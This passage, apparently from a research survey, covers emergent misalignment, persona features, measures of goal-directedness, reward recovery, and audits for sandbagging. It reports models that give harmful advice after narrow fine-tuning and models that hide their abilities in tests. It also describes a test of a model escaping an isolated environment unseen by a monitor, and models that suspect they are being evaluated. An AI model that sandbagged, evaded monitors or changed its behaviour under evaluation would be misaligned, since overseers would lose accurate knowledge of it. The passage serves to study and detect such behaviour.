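In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

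In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and measured both conduct and ability. They tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and toxic language, using questions outside the topic of the training. A conduct score of 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 means the worst possible conduct. The ability score is an average across tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

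| Model | Rise in misconduct (0 to 1) | Ability, in percentage points | Coherent answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
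| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models kept their abilities almost unchanged, and five of those six behaved clearly worse on average after the training. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached the relevant parts of the model. Models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no rise in misconduct.

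*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned against its own beliefs about Brexit or a German cannabis law. Its score on a broad knowledge test stayed within about a point of the original model's, but it scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than a model trained on the truth. This lower score does not necessarily show a loss of ability, because a less cooperative model would also follow fewer instructions.

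### Damage, a new goal or a new character

General damage does not explain these results well. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability as Ministral-3-14B, but its misconduct rose less than half as much. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in coherence but only a moderate rise in misconduct. But Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers from the misconduct scores, so for some models the scores cover only the answers that remained. This scoring rule creates part of the separation between misconduct and lost competence.

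Low rates of misalignment deserve particular caution. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd data. Training on unpopular tastes in art produced misalignment in 5.9% of its coherent answers, and training on toilet humor did so in 4.5%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest. Models mastered the insecure-code task before they became misaligned, so learning the task doesn't require the broader misconduct.

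*Re-Emergent Misalignment* defends a more specific version of the damage explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it and the ordinary version broadly misaligned to about the same extent.

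No single goal fits what these models do, which weakens the idea that they keep their skills and acquire a new goal. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' questions. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight kinds of misconduct. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often give harmful advice. If each dataset produced its own goal, those goals would explain little more than a list of the behaviors would.

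A change of character explains the mixture better, since a stock villain is rude, gives bad advice and also wants to rule the world. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that increased after fine-tuning. The most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona", is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found such patterns in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

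*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) blocked a small set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. General damage should not depend so heavily on one set of patterns. But the answers also became more coherent, so the character and some of the damage seem to arise together.

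The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment rate of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the misaligned model was therefore still capable of behaving well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for honesty. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an activation pattern associated with honesty in the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4%, so it could still be honest.

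The best-supported explanation is that the model's character changed and the model suffered some damage, but a character is neither clearly a goal nor clearly a competence. Several of the most influential patterns that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm and satire, so a model that recommends robbing a bank may be closer to playing a cynic than to wanting anyone to rob one. A test could give such a model a long task in which it can do harm only by appearing harmless. A model with a harmful goal should hide it, while a model playing a villain might announce its intentions, as emergently misaligned models often do. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark does not yet include multi-turn conversations.

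The character explanation could mean that the assistant has taken on a worse character, or that the model has lost some of its ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish between these. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the voices of many characters exactly as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, its own character would have changed without that loss of ability.

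## Measuring how far a system uses its abilities for a goal

To tell whether training changed a model's character or damaged its abilities, researchers have to measure the two separately. Most tests record only how well a model performed, which depends on both. **Goal-directedness** is the usual name for how far a given goal organizes a system's behavior. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify it, and each must assume something about the system's competence.

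### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it is worth describing a system by a goal at all. An "agent" explanation takes Dennett's intentional stance and names a goal, while a "device" explanation gives a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, like the fixed tables of reactions that Langosco and colleagues considered. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

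*P*(agent | behavior) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)),

where *M*(agent) is the probability of the behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and *M*(device) is its probability averaged over all the rules.

The test world is a grid with four balloons and a triangle that moves one square at a time. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. The assumption about competence is that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a random mistake. The observer does not know the error rate ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1.

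Suppose the triangle moves right ten times across empty squares, and each time this is the only best move toward one of the balloons. An agent that wants this balloon takes this path with probability (1 − ε)^10, which averages to 1/11. The path is unlikely under the other three goals, so its overall probability for an agent is about 1/44. A device may also repeat one move in the same situation, but the observer doesn't know in advance which of the four moves it will repeat or how reliably. Averaging over these possibilities gives a probability of 1/286. The path is therefore 6.5 times as probable for an agent as for a device, which raises the probability that the triangle is an agent from 50% to about 87%.

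Orseau and colleagues ran the full calculation on several longer paths.

| Path | Better explanation | How many times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | agent | about 900 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 100,000 |
| In circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| At random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

The 66-step path shows that a system can count as an agent without being a good one. But whether a system counts as an agent depends on which agents the observer considers. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned toward another, its path was a very poor way to reach either. The device explanation was therefore far more probable if every agent had to keep a single goal. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal on the way, the agent explanation was far more probable.

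Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that considers every possible program and favors short ones. This version again runs into the problem with Occam's razor, because a program that plans toward a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planning code. They suggest that penalizing programs for running time as well as length would make this loophole much less useful.

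### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume that it is optimizing a given utility function. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of predictions, from a perfect agent to a hopeless one. The score uses whichever prediction fits best:

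score = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(*d*) − log(1/*k*))],

where π′ runs over these policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions *d*, and *k* is the number of options at each decision. The second logarithm subtracts what an observer could achieve by guessing.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small maze with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It can smell where the cheese is, and it moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a 50/50 guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

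| Chance of moving toward the cheese | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because the measure assumes nothing about competence, so it also covers agents that do worse than chance at getting what they want. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest possible score for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would be sensible, but it would add the familiar assumption that agents usually do better than chance.

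The score also mixes skill with motivation. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese 80% of the time no matter how much it wants the cheese, and would still score only 0.19. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* makes the same criticism of behavioral measures in general, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed.

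Easy goals lower the score too. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of a perfect agent fell, because many other policies could also reach the larger goal and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. They then used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. This score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true goal did.

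The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. That goal corresponds to the reward *D* in the student's day example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, so their measure is of little use for studying a language model's goals for the text it writes.

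They also proved that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. For example, an agent with a goal for next week must also seem to have goals for tomorrow. Observers can therefore detect that an agent is pursuing something by watching it only briefly, but a high score does not show that they have found its final goal.

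### Dividing performance by ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the score. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (E[*R*(π)] − E[*R*(π₀)]) / (max E[*R*(π*c*)] − E[*R*(π₀)]).

Here E[*R*(π)] is the model's average result, E[*R*(π₀)] is the average result of acting at random, and the maximum is the best average result any policy π*c* with the model's level of skill could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its skills, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

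Suppose a model's task is to build a tall tower. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 14 cm, the model's measured skills allow at most 18 cm, and the model builds a tower of 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5. If the estimate of what its skills allow were 16 cm instead, the same tower would score 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimate these skills from how well the model does on smaller tasks. If the model also holds back on those, either deliberately or because it is equally careless with small and large tasks, the estimate is too low, and the model looks fully motivated but less able than it is. The formula can separate ability from effort only if the model makes a full effort on the smaller tasks.

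They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, and ran each task 30 times at each number of blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall. In most tasks that involve measuring, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do |
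|---|---|
| Information gathering | measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height |
| Plan and execute | divide the blocks in the same way and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text |
| Combined | do all of this without being told the heights |

Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model's skills allow in the first task from its errors in a separate task, where it had to work out the height of a single block. They simulated a model that makes errors of this size for every block and builds a tower from the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The achievable result is the average tower height over 10,000 simulations.

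Most models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without doing so and built suboptimal towers.

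The scores reflected more than how well the models performed. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers as well in the larger task as in the separate one. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, yet did no better than the others in the larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

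When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information-gathering task, its towers improved but were still well short of what it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

### What a low score can mean

Models often do worse in long conversations, which could explain a low score even if a model was using its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so conversation length didn't fully explain the low scores.

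But the check does not rule out that the models lack a further skill, which is knowing when to measure again while also planning a tower. A person who can add and can drive may still add badly while driving, and we would not call this a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the smaller tasks. The models therefore probably understood the task, but they may still have been bad at carrying out their plans.

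A model may also have other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving those goals well. Everitt and colleagues accept this, since they aim to measure only how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt. A score of 0.5 could therefore come from a model that pursues this goal weakly, or from one that pursues it strongly but weighs it against a competing goal.

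High scores are harder to interpret than low ones because the test of how well a model measures depends partly on effort. One reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, but the average of nine readings is off by only 0.3 cm. A model that stops after one reading will therefore seem less skilled than one that takes nine, even if both can calculate an average perfectly. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this test as a sign of goal-directedness. If a model already saves effort in this test, its score understates its true shortfall in the larger task.

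Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore less useful as evidence of how current models behave than as evidence that a model's performance doesn't always match how fully it uses its abilities.

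### Mazes that give no evidence

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They change the mouse's maze to show where the measures fail.

In one version, the maze contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that searches for it as well as possible behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mouse would count as goal-directed toward something it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their score is always zero when a system cannot influence the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so every mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. The score, however, measures evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence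 either way.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the score now depends on what it means to affect a utility function, since the mouse's choices do lead to different paths. But the definition seems to settle this without further interpretation. All policies have the same expected utility, and the most random one picks each move with equal probability. An observer who predicts the mouse's moves from that policy does no better than guessing, so the score is again zero.

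Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure could in theory handle such cases, because it accounts for the agent's abilities. But when random behavior does as well as anything the agent could do, the formula divides zero by zero. The measure is therefore undefined in both mazes, which is reasonable as long as nobody reports this as a lack of motivation.

A more serious objection is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can separate some of these goals by experiment, for example by swapping the piece for another or feeding the mouse first. But each answer leaves finer distinctions open, and in the windy grid, the goal that best predicted behavior was narrower than the true one. The best available reply is that researchers need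 to test only the distinctions that would change what they do, although with an AI system they may not know in advance which ones those are.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in the maze. If one mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which is true. Each mouse has to separate the other's goals from its competence while the other does the same. Game theory can be used to analyze this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

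A researcher can avoid much of this by holding one mouse's behavior fixed, treating that mouse as part of the maze, and scoring the other. This gives a definite score, but it applies only to an opponent that behaves that way. A language model that negotiates with other models could need a new score whenever one of them changes.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe the fit between a system and the model an observer uses, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree about the scores, since they describe their own definition of agency as relative to the observer. Two observers who choose the same outcomes, candidate goals and model of error will calculate the same score, so the scores are not arbitrary. But the observers must make those choices before they look at the behavior, and they can't determine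 from the behavior which choices are right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings.

### Recovering the rewards of language models

All of these measures need a goal, or a list of candidate goals, to test. Several researchers have instead applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models whose training reward they knew.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used rewards from a toxicity classifier to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover this reward by pairing harmless text from each trained model with toxic text from the same model before training, and looking for a scoring rule that gave the harmless text a higher score. The rule was a weighted sum of features from the original model's internal representation of a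 text. The recovered rewards correctly labeled 84.15% of test sentences as toxic or harmless for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The recovered rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the classifier that supplied the training reward did, so they detected toxicity well but did not exactly reproduce that reward. The method also started from pairs that differed in toxicity, which already identified the property to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model has some unknown goal would not know which pairs to choose.

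Several different rewards also fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight versions of the reward from different stages of the fitting process for the smaller model. All eight separated toxic from harmless text well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They consider this an advantage because developers can choose the version that suits their purposes, but it does not help someone who wants to know which reward the model is pursuing.

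Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. Each pair of texts makes some rewards more probable, and the distribution after one round of evidence becomes the starting point for the next. Over five rounds, the distribution became much narrower. Later rounds also gave better results when they used the average of the distribution to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to get high scores by writing repetitive or broken fragments. From the second round on, training reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward did.

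Bou and colleagues also tried to recover a reward for helpfulness, which is harder to define. The recovered reward identified the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

A narrow distribution can still be wrong. Bou and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and the distribution would narrow even if the true reward were not among them. They also assumed that the trained model's text is usually better by its own reward than the original model's text, which rules out the same reward with its sign flipped. They treated each answer as a single action with no later consequences. This removes the ambiguity between ends and means that shaping rewards create, but only by ignoring the possibility that a model gives a harmless answer now to achieve something later.

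Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs of texts that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They require the reward to score the better text in these pairs higher by a clear margin, and prove that this always shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But if the true reward scores two such texts almost equally, the requirement also excludes the true reward.

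### Motives that show and values that do not

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) measured how much of an agent's character an observer can recover from a large amount of data. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a simple grid world, each combining one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". They call these "belief systems", although the outlooks are closer to values than to beliefs about the world. They then trained neural networks to identify the characters from about 1.2 million steps of play.

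The networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, but the best one identified the moral outlook only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognize, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23.2%. Starace and Soule explain that good, neutral and law-abiding characters all help others, though for different reasons, while characters who aren't evil rarely exploit others. It is hard to tell whether an AI system is well-meaning or merely following rules for the same reason.

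The high figure for motivations depends on favorable conditions. The motivations are close to descriptions of behavior, since a character that wants speed takes few actions. Starace and Soule also kept only the games in which the model played its character consistently. The networks' input included questions the characters asked, such as what a scepter was worth. Most importantly, the networks learned from thousands of labeled examples by the same model. Like the method that infers rewards directly from examples of behavior, they relied on the agents all turning goals into actions in the same way.

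Starace and Soule tested that assumption by having three other language models play the same characters, without retraining the networks.

| Model playing the characters | Moral outlook identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

In blind ratings by a separate judge, the larger Llama model played its characters as coherently and faithfully as the other models did. Yet the network labeled 99% of the Llama model's games "lawful good", whatever character the model was playing. A company that trained such a network on one model and used it to monitor the next could get the same reassuring label for every agent it checked.

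## Telling inability from unwillingness in language models

Everitt and colleagues' scores and METR's review of Anthropic's models both rely on judgments about what a model can do. Checking these judgments requires an account of what it means for a model to be able to do something it isn't doing.

### Ability as success when trying

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still misjudge some of them when distracted or in poor light, so their performance varies while their competence stays the same. Similarly, rewording a prompt can greatly change a language model's score even though the network hasn't changed.

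This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, such as a particular prompt. But success can be a coincidence. Kevin might be sorting the vases by how worn they are, or might have memorized which are fakes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding.

Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional analysis of model abilities. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They test whether a model is trying by changing the prompt in two ways. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep its answer when the word "plus" replaces "+". The model that always says 57 fails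 the first check, and a model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

To measure ability, evaluators discard outputs that were not attempts and calculate the success rate among the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, used a similar calculation in December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, describes a simulated test in which models tried to leave an isolated environment without alerting a monitor. With the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, but it refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused equally often with these protections, it succeeded in only about 16% of all runs. The 16% better predicts what the model would do if asked. The 45% is a better measure of its ability, although it could be too high if the model tended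 to refuse the harder cases.

### Whether the definition is circular

If ability depends on trying, and trying means having a goal, then competence seems to be defined in terms of goals, and the two can't be separated. Harding and Sharadin respond with a minimal notion of trying, which concerns what a particular output is directed at and requires no general desires or intentions inside the model. A wrong output can still count as an attempt, so evaluators can decide whether a model tried before they check whether it succeeded, and the definition is not circular.

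However, the test for trying can give the wrong answer when a model fails on purpose. Suppose a model answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, always one too low, however the question is worded. It passes both checks, so it seems to be trying to add and getting it wrong, but it might be adding correctly and then subtracting one. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test can't distinguish two aims that lead to the same behavior under all conditions, and that behavior in general doesn't determine which explanation is best. They suggest that evaluators may have to look inside the model. The definition therefore doesn't resolve the original ambiguity about ability, because it depends on what the model is trying to do, which is also ambiguous.

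The definition also makes ability easier to establish than inability. One prompt that gets correct sums from the model shows that it can add, but even after a hundred prompts fail, another might still work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by listing the conditions that describe an evaluation, including the model's settings, its tools and how much text it may produce.

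### Agents that cannot try

Philosophers have long known that asking whether someone would succeed if they tried gives the wrong answer about what some people can do. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the problem of agents who are unable to try. Someone with a paralyzing fear of heights might cross a rope bridge easily if they tried, but if they can't make themselves step onto it, most of us would say they can't cross. Trying can also get in the way of success. Harding and Sharadin mention a dancer who becomes so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails about.

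A language model could be in a similar position. Developers use human feedback to train models not to produce hate speech, for example. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves its ability intact, because the training changes the network relatively little, and clever prompts or a little more training can undo it. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say it has lost the ability.

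Harding and Sharadin point to a repair that other philosophers have proposed. On this view, people can do something if trying some action available to them would bring it about. For instance, the nervous dancer might dance well by trying to follow her partner. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model would almost never produce such text, so it counts as unable.

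A model that is unwilling enough is therefore unable by definition. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to offer exactly this model to the public, but much less for anyone worried about what the model could do after a small change. Harding and Sharadin treat a model given further training as a new model, but they accept that if very little training produces a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

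### An audit with a known answer

A model is **sandbagging** when it conceals its true ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether auditors could detect this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify those two models and the tests on which they underperformed.

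To be sure that the sandbagging models had the ability they concealed, the researchers required a secret password in the prompt to raise each one's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. The password could not give any help with the questions. The three honest models could score at most 5 points lower than the models they were made from. The red team could also give any of the five models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

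The blue team first spent up to 160 hours on the models without being allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model. This training exposed the sandbagging model it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

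| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | missed sandbagging and made honest models look suspicious |
| Changing the prompt | did not reliably restore performance |
| Probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity | detected one sandbagging model on many tests, but harmless habits caused false alarms |
| Training on one correct demonstration from the same test | restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but sometimes improved honest ones too |
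| Training on demonstrations from other tests | did not restore performance |
| Training the model not to refuse | did not restore performance |

Restoring a concealed ability was therefore much easier than showing that the model had concealed it. A developer who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be can use its score after training, whatever caused the lower score before it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. But the training doesn't show whether the model was concealing anything, which matters for deciding how far to trust its other results.

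The contest involved only ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single blue team, so it can't provide reliable error rates. The tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of the work models do. And the red team had trained the underperformance in directly. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained this way may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals, because that model might resist the training. A model with its own goals might be easier to catch, though, if it wrote down its reasons.

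### What a higher score after training means

A demonstration may raise a model's score for any of three reasons. The model may have been withholding the ability. It may have had the ability but not used it, perhaps because it answered too hastily or misunderstood the required format. Or the demonstration may have taught it something new.

The amount of training helps to judge whether it taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had. Suppose a model's score on 100 factual questions rises from 40 to 65 after it sees one worked answer to a different question. One answer can't contain the facts needed for 25 others, so the model must have known most of them already. But if the questions were all puzzles that yield to the same trick, one worked answer could have taught the trick. With thousands of demonstrations, the model could plausibly have learned something new in either case.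 Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of training needed.

Other observations can help too, but none of them settles the question alone.

| Observation | If the ability was withheld | If it was present but unused | If it was newly taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration is enough | possible | possible | unlikely, unless the questions share a simple method |
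| Scores also rise on tests without demonstrations | only if the model stops withholding everywhere | likely if the same bad habit affected all the tests | only if the tests need the same skill |
| Before training, the model did better when the same questions came up in ordinary work | likely | possible, if that work made the task clearer | does not fit |
| Before training, the right answers could be read from its internal activity | possible | possible | does not fit |

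In the audit, demonstrations from other tests failed to restore the sandbagging models' performance, even though the researchers knew the models had the ability. So if training on one test improves only the score on that test, the model may already have had the ability rather than learned a narrow new skill.

Distinguishing a withheld ability from an unused one is harder than ruling out new learning, because a single demonstration can bring out either. A hasty model and a deceptive one may give the same wrong answers before the demonstration and improve by the same amount after it. The most useful comparison is between tests and ordinary work. A hasty model should be hasty in both, while a model that makes mistakes to appear weak to evaluators has no reason to make them when it detects no evaluation. This comparison works only if the model can't distinguish tests from ordinary work.

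Auditors also need to know how often honest models improve. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are sandbagging, and one demonstration improves all 10 of them along with 30 of the 90 honest models. An auditor who accuses every model that improves will be wrong three times out of four. Auditors could estimate how often honest models improve by training many models known to be honest. The assumption that a little training teaches little can therefore be tested, unlike many of the assumptions used to infer goals.

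### Restoring performance without training

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, restored withheld performance without changing a model's weights. They gave four open models the same multiple-choice questions under two prompts, one telling the model to answer correctly and the other giving it an incentive to answer incorrectly. They compared the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text, under the two prompts.

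For each condition, they linked the 25% of head pairs whose activity varied together most strongly across 400 questions. They also sorted the heads into groups whose members worked closely together when the model answered honestly. Heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model underperformed, in all four models and with all four sorting methods. The average head lost links to between 0.3% and 1.7% of the other heads. This change is small, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 percentage points.

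Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, at the last position before the answer. In all 16 combinations of model and method, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. The amount recovered varied between models. Accuracy in the honest condition fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

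Switching off part of a network gives it no new information about the questions, so this result is better evidence that the ability was already there than improvement after training would be. It doesn't show that the heads were responsible for a decision to withhold correct answers. They may have carried the prompt's request for wrong answers, in which case switching them off kept that request from affecting the model's answers. A useful control would be a prompt that asks for some other unusual behavior without lowering accuracy.

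Auditors would struggle to use this method on an unfamiliar model. Niyigaba and colleagues knew when the models were underperforming because they had caused it, and they needed an honest run for comparison. An auditor has no such run if a model scores badly on every version of a test. The small effect on honest accuracy also offers limited reassurance, because those models were already answering as well as they could. A model that merely fails to use an ability might improve when some of its heads are switched off, which would again make it look dishonest.

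### Models that suspect a test

A model's behavior in tests is hard to compare with its behavior in ordinary work if the model often suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) and its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warn that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (also reported by 凤凰网).

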